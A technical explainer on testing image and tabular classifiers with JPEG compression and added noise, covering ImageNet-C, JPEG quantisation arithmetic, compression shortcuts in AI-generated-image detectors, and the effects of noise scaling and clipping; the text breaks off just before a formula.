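# Testing image and tabular classifiers with JPEG compression and added noise

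## What a corruption test measures and why it is used

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might name the animal in a photograph, identify the disease on a leaf, or predict from a row of a table whether a borrower will repay. Developers fit the classifier to a training set of labelled examples, then measure its accuracy, the share of right answers, on a separate labelled test set. The usual benchmark for image classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images that researchers commonly use for testing.

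In a corruption test, the tester applies a fixed transformation, called the corruption, to every input in a test set and leaves the labels unchanged. The tester then runs the classifier on the altered copies and compares its accuracy with its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on the original inputs. One such corruption is JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail. Another is random noise added to pixel values or to the numbers in a table row. The tester chooses the corruption without reference to the classifier, so the same corruption is applied for every classifier.

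### Distribution shift

A test score predicts accuracy in use well only if the data in use resemble the test data. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking input to label does not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. In label shift, the labels change in frequency but each class looks the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the correct label for the same input is different. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

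Distribution shift can make a classifier fail even if it did very well in testing. The same chapter describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It was short of healthy volunteers, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels and many other ways besides the disease, but those differences would not have helped diagnose real patients.

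A corruption test changes only the inputs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a recent benchmark of artificial distortions, describes this as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, with no change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input. Class proportions also stay the same, because the tester corrupts every image and drops none. A classifier that handles noisy scans perfectly may therefore still fail when a disease becomes more common or doctors redefine it.

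A second distinction concerns where the changed data come from. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. A noisy copy of the ImageNet validation set is a synthetic shift. Natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers gathered to reproduce the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Taori and colleagues regard synthetic shifts as a good starting point because they are precisely defined and apply to any image. Natural shifts can involve lighting, composition and types of object at once, and nobody can specify exactly what changed.

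### Average case and worst case

The standard definition of what the test measures comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let f be the classifier, D the distribution of ordinary labelled examples (x, y), and C a set of corruptions, each of them a function c that turns an input x into a degraded input c(x). The corruption robustness of f is

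$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

The inner term is the accuracy under one corruption. The outer term averages that accuracy over all the corruptions, using weights that Hendrycks and Dietterich intend to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world.

The weights can matter a good deal. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of JPEG-compressed images right, 60% of noisy ones and 30% of blurred ones. With equal weights, its corruption robustness is 60%. If 80% of the degraded images it receives are JPEGs, 10% are noisy and 10% are blurred, the figure is 81%. Real frequencies are hard to obtain, and benchmarks tend to weight every corruption equally. The resulting score is an average over a chosen list of corruptions, which is not quite the quantity in the definition.

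Adversarial testing looks for the worst case instead. An adversarial example is an input with a small change crafted to make one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where δ is the change, the double bars measure its size, and b is a small budget that it may not exceed. In practice the attacker usually picks a separate δ for each image. A high corruption score is no protection against such an attacker, because random noise is very unlikely to hit on the one pattern that does the damage. The case for the average is that most classifiers have no attacker to contend with. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a network in practical use is unlikely to meet such carefully chosen noise, and much more likely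 to meet defects from taking, sending or storing the image.

### ImageNet-C

In the main early study of this kind, Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet images under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. They found that blur and noise reduced accuracy much more than compression did. Hendrycks and Dietterich review other work from those years. Some of these studies compared networks with people on noisy images, while others retrained networks on blurred images and found that training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

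With each group choosing its own distortions and strengths, results were hard to compare, and a researcher could always pick the distortions that flattered a new method. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C partly to prevent this. They applied 15 corruptions from four families to the ImageNet validation images:

| Family | Corruptions | Where they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
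| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; frosted panes; a camera moving quickly; a camera moving towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and the object's colour; stretching of small regions; enlarging a low-resolution image; lossy compression |

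Each corruption has five preset severity levels, ranging, in Hendrycks and Dietterich's words, "from negligible to pulverizing". This produces 75 versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruptions also vary between images at the same level, so no two images share the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich's main score, the mean corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of an older reference network.

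Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the finished ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images with Gaussian noise also contain some compression. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of noise alone has to generate the images again and save them in a lossless format.

The benchmark's rule is that researchers should not train on the 15 corruptions, and should say so if they do. They may train on other distortions, including uniform noise. The benchmark also provides four extra corruptions for tuning a method during development, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

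CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10, a much smaller benchmark with 10,000 test images. According to *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), each image file begins with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5, and all the image files share a single label file. A corruption test therefore needs little more than altered copies of labeled test images.

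### Reasons for using the test

Most users probably choose corruption tests because they require less labelling. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. The images came from field surveys in two districts of Bangladesh, where local agronomists identified the diseased plots and a horticulture professor reviewed the classes. Collecting a second set under worse conditions would have meant repeating much of this work. Instead, they applied five corruptions at five severity levels to their existing test images.

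The network scored 99.57% on the clean images. Under JPEG compression, it stayed above 95% up to level 4 and fell to 67.81% at level 5. With added noise, it still scored 97.11% at level 2, but dropped to 67.33% at level 3 and 20.16% at level 5. These drops could not have been predicted from the clean score. Mandal and colleagues attribute the strong JPEG results partly to their images all being in JPEG format already, so the results may reflect the network's familiarity with JPEG images as much as its robustness to compression.

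A corruption test also lets the tester control the strength of the corruption, which real data rarely allow. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) studied a system that finds people in images. It is a detector, not a classifier, but the same reasoning applies. On real photographs, its performance looked roughly constant from bright scenes to dark ones. But of the 9,650 labelled views of people in the test set, which count some people more than once because the photographs were in slices, fewer than 100 were really dark, with an average of under 100 electrons per pixel at the camera sensor. The researchers therefore took 500 well-lit views and darkened each one in steps, adjusting the noise to match the physics of the sensor. As the light fell from 1,000 to 10 electrons per pixel, the detector's main score fell from 30% to 10% or less, and below 3.5 electrons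 it found nobody. Because the same 500 views appeared at every level, only the change in light could explain this decline, which had not shown up in the results on real photographs. The figures assume a camera that does not raise its sensitivity in the dark, so they overstate the problem for one that does.

ImageNet-C is a fixed set of files with public code, so two laboratories that test the same model on it should get the same number. Li and colleagues say it has long been the de facto standard for testing image models on unfamiliar data.

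Finally, noise and compression occur in practice. Photons reach a sensor at random times, which produces shot noise. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) treats this noise as unavoidable even with a perfect sensor. The electronics add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian but has more extreme values than a true Gaussian. However, most corruption tests use plain Gaussian noise, which, unlike shot noise, does not depend on the brightness of the scene.

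Consumer services need to compress users' images to store and send them cheaply, as Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) note in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*. *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (2018) reports that Facebook recompressed every upload, while Twitter recompressed only files above a certain size. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) passed 60,000 images through three social networks and estimated the JPEG quality factor of the resulting files. This encoder setting commonly runs from 1 to 100, with lower values causing more loss. Their estimates were 85 for Telegram, 87 for X and from 61 to 92 for Facebook, often with a reduction in image size as well.

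Those are mild settings. Dodge and Karam saw no significant loss of accuracy in their four networks between quality 100 and 20, and a clear decline only below 10. Ehrlich and colleagues found a significant loss of performance across a range of tasks, but at high compression. Compression is so widespread that testing for it is justified, though not necessarily at the strengths that cause large losses.

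### Two assumptions

The test relies on the assumption that the true label survives the corruption. In one sense it always does, because a photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog however much noise is added. But the corruption may remove the evidence needed to identify the frog. If nothing in the corrupted image distinguishes a frog from a toad, the test still counts a wrong answer as an error, even though the classifier is not at fault.

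Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, studied where this point lies for people. They showed 7,718 participants images under 14 types of corruption, each image for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. They measured all the corruptions on a common scale of visual change, from 0 (the original image) to 1 (all visual information gone). Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point. For noise, the quick decline began at about 0.8, beyond which most of the information people need to recognise the object is gone.

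Below the turning point, errors are due to the classifier rather than to lost evidence in the image. In Dodge and Karam's study, average accuracy was under 20% at the second-highest noise level, a standard deviation of 90, though people could still recognise the images easily. Above the turning point, the cause of errors is less clear. The best models in Shen and colleagues' study did better than people at the highest noise levels, so some usable evidence remained in images that people could not recognise. Human performance is a useful check on whether enough evidence remains, but classifiers can exceed it.

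How much an input can be corrupted before its label stops being correct also depends on the task. In Mandal and colleagues' data, flea-beetle damage appears as scattered pinholes about a millimetre wide, which the network already confused with ordinary wear on healthy leaves. Strong noise could plausibly hide the pinholes while leaving the leaf recognisable as a radish leaf. Labels for broad categories, such as the sixteen in the human study, remain correct under much stronger corruption. Table rows are harder to judge, because nobody can tell at a glance whether the label still fits the altered numbers. Natural test sets can avoid this problem with the extra work of human review. Taori and colleagues chose sets in which people had reviewed the images to make sure that the labels were right.

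The other assumption, that the score carries some information about real conditions, is more doubtful. A corruption changes one thing in a known way, whereas a cheap phone at dusk changes the noise, focus, colours and compression together. The training data may also have included the corruption, which Li and colleagues argue is now normal for models trained on images from the web. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Mandal and colleagues, who photographed their leaves under controlled light against a plain background, call their corruption results a proxy and list a test on images from real field conditions as future work.

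## Compressing test images with JPEG

To corrupt test images with JPEG compression, a tester saves each image at a low quality factor, opens the saved copy and passes it to the classifier. This takes only a few lines of code, but the classifier's accuracy also depends on how the tester resizes, stores and loads the images.

### How JPEG discards detail

The encoder converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is a weighted sum, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and the colour channels record how far the blue and red values are from it. Tribblix's *CJPEG(1)*, the manual for the command-line encoder of the widely used libjpeg library, gives this conversion as the default. People see fine detail better in brightness than in colour, so most encoders reduce the resolution of the colour channels. A common setting keeps one value per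 colour channel for every two-by-two square of pixels, which discards three-quarters of the colour values.

Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies a discrete cosine transform. If f(x, y) is the shifted value at column x and row y of a block, the transform produces 64 coefficients:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

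Here u and v run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The first coefficient, F(0,0), is eight times the block's average. Each other coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from broad gradients at low u and v to fine checks at high u and v. The transform is reversible, so it loses almost no information.

The next step causes most of the loss. The encoder divides each coefficient by the matching entry in an 8-by-8 quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder later multiplies that number by the same entry. Suppose a coefficient is 50 and its table entry is 32. 50/32 is about 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the decoder restores the coefficient as 64. If the entry is 114, the result rounds to 0 and the coefficient's pattern disappears from the block. Entries for fine patterns are mostly larger than entries for broad ones, so fine texture tends to disappear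 first. Finally, the encoder packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

The quality factor determines the size of the table entries. It is not part of the JPEG standard, as Ehrlich and colleagues point out, but much software follows libjpeg's rule. For a quality factor Q and a base entry B, libjpeg computes a percentage S and then the entry T:

$$S=\begin{cases}\lfloor 5000/Q\rfloor & Q<50\\ 200-2Q & Q\ge 50\end{cases}\qquad T=\min\!\left(255,\ \max\!\left(1,\ \left\lfloor\frac{B\,S+50}{100}\right\rfloor\right)\right)$$

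The first brightness entry has a base value of 16 and stays at 16 at quality 50, where the percentage is 100. The same drop in quality can do different amounts of damage. Going from 90 to 80 raises the first entry from 3 to 6, while going from 20 to 10 raises it from 40 to 80. *Disentangling Image Distortions in Deep Feature Space* (Bianco, Celona and Napoletano, 2020) uses nine unevenly spaced JPEG levels, chosen so that people could tell them apart: 80, 60, 45, 30, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2.

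The Python library yamle includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, in which the five severity levels use quality factors of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7. The libjpeg rule gives these entries:

| Severity level | Quality factor | Percentage S | First brightness entry | Smallest step in a block's average brightness (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 200 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 277 | 44 | 5.5 |
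| 3 | 15 | 333 | 53 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 500 | 80 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 714 | 114 | 14.3 |

The last column is the first entry divided by eight, because the first coefficient is eight times the block's average. At level 5 a block can have fewer than 20 different average brightnesses, so a smooth sky turns into visible squares. The rule also raises 42 of the 64 brightness entries to the cap of 255. A pattern with one of those entries is kept only if its coefficient is about 128 or more, and few fine textures are that strong.

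*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) lists blockiness, colour shifts and ringing among the defects of heavy JPEG compression. Ringing means faint ripples beside a sharp edge. JPEG represents an edge as a sum of many wave patterns, and the ripples appear when rounding removes some of those patterns. Colours shift because JPEG rounds the colour channels in their own coarse steps, and because each colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image when colour is stored at reduced resolution.

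The same severity number means much milder compression on small images. For 64-pixel images, the code in yamle uses qualities of 65, 58, 50, 40 and 25, and for images of 32 pixels or less it uses 80, 65, 58, 50 and 40. The harshest JPEG setting for a 32-pixel image therefore has a higher quality factor than the mildest one for a full-size image, so "JPEG, level 3" is not comparable across the two sizes. The milder settings make some sense, since a 32-pixel image contains only 16 blocks, compared with 784 in a 224-pixel image.

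### Choices that change the result

Ehrlich and colleagues compress the full-size photograph before resizing and cropping it for the classifier. They argue that compressing it afterwards would cause an unrealistically large loss of quality. ImageNet-C does compress afterwards. The function in *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the code on PyPI, accepts an image already 224 by 224 pixels.

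The order of compression and resizing changes the size of the JPEG blocks in the image that the classifier receives. A typical classifier shrinks a 500-by-375 photograph until its short side is 256 pixels, then cuts out a 224-pixel square. If the tester compresses first, the shrinking reduces each block from 8 pixels across to about 5.5 and averages away some of the error. Compressing last leaves the blocks 8 pixels across, so each covers more than twice as much of the scene. The difference is far greater for a 4,000-by-3,000 phone photograph, because shrinking it makes the original file's blocks less than a pixel wide.

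Some measurements by Wu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *DailyMAE*, fit this account. They tested one ImageNet classifier on copies of the validation set saved at several sizes and quality factors. When the longest side was at most 500 pixels, lowering the quality from 100 to 90 reduced accuracy from 83.71% to 83.48%. When it was at most 256 pixels, the same change reduced accuracy from 83.58% to 82.21%, a drop about six times as large.

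The right order for compressing and resizing test images depends on the purpose of the test. If an app sends full-size compressed photographs to a server, the test should compress before resizing. If the service shrinks uploads and then compresses them, the test should resize first.

Most test images are already JPEGs. ImageNet's photographs mostly have a quality factor of 96, according to *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), so "clean" accuracy on ImageNet is accuracy on lightly compressed images. Some local copies have lost more information. The dataset tool datadings can recompress ImageNet while packing it. If a user turns compression on, the default quality is 85, and the tool also shrinks large images. A tester who inherits such a copy could easily mistake it for the original.

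Compressing an image twice also differs from compressing it once at the lower quality. For example, if a coefficient is 46 and the table entry is 38, a single compression rounds 46/38 to 1 and restores 38, an error of 8. If an earlier compression had used an entry of 30, it would have rounded 46/30 to 2 and restored 60. The later compression would then round 60/38 to 2 and restore 76, an error of 30. In other cases the two errors partly cancel. Resizing or cropping the image between compressions also moves the block boundaries, so the two sets of blocks no longer line up. It is safest to start from lossless originals or, where none exist, to report the quality of the files the test started from.

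A JPEG file doesn't store its quality factor, but it does contain the quantisation tables. If these match libjpeg's tables for some quality factor, the tester can work out the setting. Some programs use their own tables, so "quality 80" may be a different amount of compression in different programs.

The software that loads the images can also affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared images compressed with Pillow, the usual Python imaging library, and with libjpeg-turbo inside FFCV, a fast data loader. With the same classifier, quality factor and maximum size, accuracy was lower with FFCV in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.39 points. At quality 90 and a maximum of 500 pixels, switching from Pillow to FFCV lowered accuracy by 0.38 points, more than the 0.23 points lost by going from quality 100 to 90 within Pillow. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the JPEG implementations. That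 may not be the whole explanation, since many builds of Pillow also use libjpeg-turbo, and the two loaders may resize images differently. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two laboratories' JPEG results is weak evidence about their classifiers.

One remedy is for everyone to use the same files. Hendrycks and Dietterich's instructions for ImageNet-C, which appear in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend using the downloadable images instead of computing corruptions in memory, so that results are consistent. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich lightly compressed the images when saving them, which removed a little of the finest noise. Images in the JPEG category have been compressed at least three times: in the original ImageNet files, as the test corruption, and for storage. Results from the downloaded files are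 therefore not interchangeable with results from corruptions computed in memory, and a report should state which it used. For a new test set, saving the decoded pixels once as lossless PNG files makes the test repeatable without adding further compression loss.

JPEG settings can affect models' rankings as well as their scores. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at JPEG qualities of 70, 80, 90 and the default. People can barely see differences in this range. Rankings changed markedly on one task from BLINK, a benchmark that uses markers such as labelled red circles to point at parts of an image. On MME, a general benchmark, only one pair among nine models swapped places. Rankings probably shift because models with nearly equal scores change places easily. The paper recommends a standard JPEG quality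 or lossless files for benchmarks that use markers.

### Accuracy at different quality factors

The most useful systematic results for ordinary classifiers are still those of Ehrlich and colleagues from 2020. They tested nine ImageNet networks at every tenth quality factor from 10 to 90, using libjpeg and compressing before resizing. Seven of the nine appear here, with accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Original files | Quality 90 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
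|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B3 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| Inception V3 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.1 | 59.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 57.6 |

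At quality 90, no network's accuracy changed by more than a quarter of a percentage point. At quality 50, all nine lost between 0.8 and 1.5 points, and at quality 20 between 2.9 and 5.4. Losses then grew faster, and at quality 10 they ranged from 6.7 points for EfficientNet B3 to 14.2 for VGG-19. The only changes in the networks' ranking at quality 10 were that Inception V3 had overtaken ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-18 had just overtaken MobileNetV2.

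These figures support the earlier point that compression on social networks, at estimated qualities of 61 to 92, is mild for a classifier of everyday objects. All five of ImageNet-C's JPEG levels are harsher, and the last is below quality 10, a range that Ehrlich and colleagues did not think worth testing because they judged that little information survives there. These accuracies cannot be compared with ResNet-50's JPEG corruption error of 77 on ImageNet-C, which is a ratio to another network's errors on images compressed after resizing.

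JPEG compression harms performance more on tasks that depend on finer detail. Ehrlich and colleagues found that at quality 10 an object detector, Faster R-CNN, lost 42% of its score, whereas ResNet-50 lost 16% of its accuracy. Of two programs that detect AI-generated images, one fell from 93.8% to 53.3%, close to guessing, at quality 90, a setting that barely affects ImageNet classifiers. The other still scored 99.3% at quality 50 and dropped sharply only at quality 10. The table above is therefore a poor guide to, say, a classifier of skin lesions or fabric defects, which would need its own curve of accuracy against JPEG quality.

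Accuracy can drop because compression removed information needed to classify the image, or because compressed images look different from those the classifier was trained on. Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, tried to separate these causes by training classifiers further on compressed images, which should not recover accuracy lost to missing information. They used WebP, BPG and two neural compression methods instead of JPEG, and measured compression in bits per pixel (ImageNet's original files average 5.2). With BPG at 0.1 bits per pixel, an extreme setting, accuracy fell from 81% to 59.5%, and further training raised it to 73%. So at least 13.5 of the 21.5 lost points were due to the unfamiliar look of compressed images. Missing information accounts for at most the other 8 points, since a better-trained network might recover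 some of them too. Extra training on the original images did not raise accuracy, so the recovery was not simply the result of training longer.

More recent work has mostly moved to vision-language models. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of over a million compressed images and divided the performance loss the same way. They concluded that only the part due to unfamiliarity can be repaired, and reported that a single add-on module improved performance by 10% to 30% across compression methods and file sizes.

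Tolerance for compression varies widely between models. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, compression below a measured threshold left the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged, while heavy compression changed an average of 16% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These models are now old, so their results are weak evidence of where current ones begin to fail. A tester needs to measure each model's tolerance again at several quality factors.

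### When compression history reveals the label

The most serious JPEG problem found so far affects classifiers that separate real photographs from AI-generated images. Real photographs usually come from cameras or the web as JPEGs, while researchers tend to save generated images as lossless PNGs. Grommelt and colleagues examined six datasets for this task and found essentially the same split in all of them. On such data, a network can score well by detecting JPEG compression, without learning anything about generated images. The blood test that compared older patients with university students had the same kind of flaw.

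Grommelt and colleagues showed that networks trained to detect generated images can learn to associate JPEG compression with real photographs. They used GenImage, a large dataset that pairs JPEG photographs from ImageNet with PNG images from eight generators, and trained a ResNet-50 detector on each generator's subset. When they compressed the test images, accuracy dropped sharply even at JPEG quality 95, and almost all the new errors were generated images labelled as real.

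That result alone was ambiguous, since compression might have erased traces left by the generators. So they took real photographs of faces that had never been compressed, which contain no such traces, and gave them to the detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney. It labelled 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real. Heavier compression raised this to 94.8% at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. This is hard to explain unless the detector was treating JPEG artefacts as a sign of a real photograph.

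They then trained new detectors on photographs with a quality factor of 96 and generated images compressed at the same setting. Average accuracy on test images at quality 95, across all pairs of training and test generators, rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the original detectors had done little better than chance on these lightly compressed images.

In data like these, a corruption test may make a detector look fragile when the tester has merely removed a clue that should never have been there. It can also produce an apparent improvement. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a detection method whose score rose when the images were compressed to quality 50. The real images were already JPEGs, so compression changed them less than it changed the PNGs. After the researchers re-encoded every image at quality 95, the rise halved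 from 0.022 to 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Almost all of the remaining rise came from one generator with low-resolution images.

The simplest way to look for the problem before training is to tabulate file format, image size and quantisation tables separately for each class. The classes can differ in compression even when every file is a JPEG. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection of JPEGs in which all the sampled real images shared one quantisation table and all the sampled generated images shared another, so the file headers alone were enough to separate the sampled images perfectly. Testers can also compare the average number of bytes per pixel, but this is weaker evidence because detailed scenes need larger files at any compression setting.

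A file's header shows only the most recent save, so a JPEG saved as a PNG has a PNG header but keeps its block artefacts in the pixels. Grommelt and colleagues found one dataset whose real images were mostly JPEGs saved as PNGs. Testers therefore need to trace where the images came from, and to test the trained classifier as well as the files. The test with uncompressed real photographs is a good model for testing the classifier. Testers can compress images of one class at a time and see whether the predictions shift towards the class that had more compression in training. *BIAS-ID* (2026) generalises this idea by separately measuring how a transformation shifts a detector's scores on real and on generated images. It also gives an example of a detector that is unbiased but ineffective, so passing the check does not guarantee accuracy.

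Repairing the data is difficult. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes saving every image with the same procedure and identical quantisation tables. The headers then no longer distinguish real images from generated ones, but photographs that began as JPEGs have been compressed twice and the generated images only once. Grommelt and colleagues make the same objection to random JPEG compression during training. They instead select real images saved at one quality and compress the generated ones once to match. This avoids the unequal compression, but it means discarding photographs with other settings.

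It is best to start from images that have never been compressed, where such files exist. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one such test set, Synthbuster, in which both classes are in raw format, so a good score can't come from JPEG artefacts. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports retraining a detector only on PNGs, then testing it on the same images as PNGs and as JPEGs at quality 95 and 75. Performance stayed high on all three versions. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't rely on file format, provided that the real PNGs were not converted from JPEGs.

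Researchers have documented this failure best in detectors of generated images, but it could arise in any task where the classes come from different sources. For example, one hospital might supply most of the scans that show a disease and another most of the healthy scans.

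## Adding Gaussian or uniform noise to test images

Adding random noise takes even less code than JPEG compression, because it needs no encoder. But the strength of the noise that reaches the classifier depends on the pixel scale, clipping and the order of the steps.

### The procedure

The tester starts with an image at the size the classifier accepts and divides every pixel value by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1. A random number generator draws a separate value for each colour channel of each pixel, and the tester adds these values to the image. The tester then clips the results, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Finally, the tester multiplies by 255 and rounds to whole numbers, as an ordinary 8-bit image file requires.

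For example, a pixel value of 200 becomes 0.784. If the random draw is −0.15, the sum is 0.634 and the pixel ends up at 162. If the draw is +0.30, the sum is 1.084, which is clipped to 1, and the pixel ends up at 255.

The code in yamle follows all these steps except rounding, which happens when another program saves the image. Rounding hardly matters, since it adds an error of only about 0.3 on the 0–255 scale. Forgetting to clip is more serious because many programs turn 260 into 4 when converting it to 8 bits, making a pixel that should be white almost black.

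Noise drawn separately for each colour channel produces coloured specks, while a single draw shared by all three channels produces grey specks and changes brightness more. Under JPEG's brightness formula, independent noise with standard deviation s in each channel gives brightness noise with standard deviation √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) × s, or about 0.67s. Shared noise gives the full s, about 1.5 times as much.

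The noise differs on every run unless the tester fixes the random seed or saves the images. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) tested a network design inspired by Conway's Game of Life. They gave every network in a comparison the same corrupted images, so random differences in the noise could not favor any of them. They generated the images themselves because they wanted nine severity levels. Their procedure gave the same results as the published files for CIFAR-10-C and for MNIST-C, a similar benchmark of handwritten digits.

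### Matching Gaussian and uniform noise

Gaussian noise with standard deviation s has the density

$$p(n)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-n^2/(2s^2)}$$

so small values are common, large ones are rare, and no value is impossible. Uniform noise on (−a, a) has the density 1/(2a) inside that interval and 0 outside it. Its variance is

$$\int_{-a}^{a}\frac{n^2}{2a}\,dn=\frac{a^2}{3}$$

Uniform noise on [−a, a] has variance a²/3, which matches the variance of Gaussian noise with standard deviation s when a = s√3. If a tester uses the same number for a and s, the uniform noise's standard deviation is only 58% as large as the Gaussian noise's.

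For full-size images, yamle's adapted ImageNet-C code sets s to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) independently found the same five levels by adding Gaussian noise of known strengths to clean images and matching the results to the ImageNet-C files. The table converts these levels to the 0–255 scale, gives the matching uniform noise, and shows how often clipping changes a mid-grey pixel (value 0.5).

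| Severity level | s (0–1 scale) | s (0–255 scale) | Matching a (0–1) | Matching a (0–255) | Mid-grey pixels clipped, Gaussian | Mid-grey pixels clipped, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 0.139 | 35.3 | almost none | none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 0.208 | 53.0 | 0.003% | none |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 0.312 | 79.5 | 0.5% | none |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | 0.450 | 114.8 | 5.4% | none |
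| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | 0.658 | 167.8 | 18.8% | 24.0% |

About one Gaussian noise value in twelve is larger in magnitude than the largest possible value of uniform noise with the same standard deviation. This probably makes little difference to most image classifiers, because their early layers add up weighted values from many pixels, and sums of many independent values tend towards a Gaussian distribution whichever kind of noise the tester used. Training on uniform noise, which ImageNet-C's rules allow, is therefore close to training on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test's corruptions.

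As with JPEG, each severity level is milder for small images. In yamle, the levels for images of 32 pixels or less run from 0.04 to 0.10, so the harshest is milder than level 2 for a full-size image. Other studies use different scales. For example, the nine noise levels in Bianco and colleagues' study have standard deviations from 0.03 to 1.89. It is therefore best to report s and its scale alongside any severity number.

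It isn't clear whether level 5 is still a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, from level 3 upward. The benchmark leaves out level 5 for all corruptions, on the grounds that it often obscures the object. But Dodge and Karam thought people could easily see through noise with a standard deviation of 90, which is only slightly weaker than level 5. Neither judgement was based on measured human accuracy, and whether level 5 is fair probably depends on how large the object is in the image.

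### What clipping does to dark and bright regions

Clipping affects black and white pixels most. Half of all draws are negative, and a black pixel cannot get any darker, so half of the pixels in a black region stay black while the rest turn brighter. The region's average therefore rises. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, give the exact average of a clipped pixel whose original value is y:

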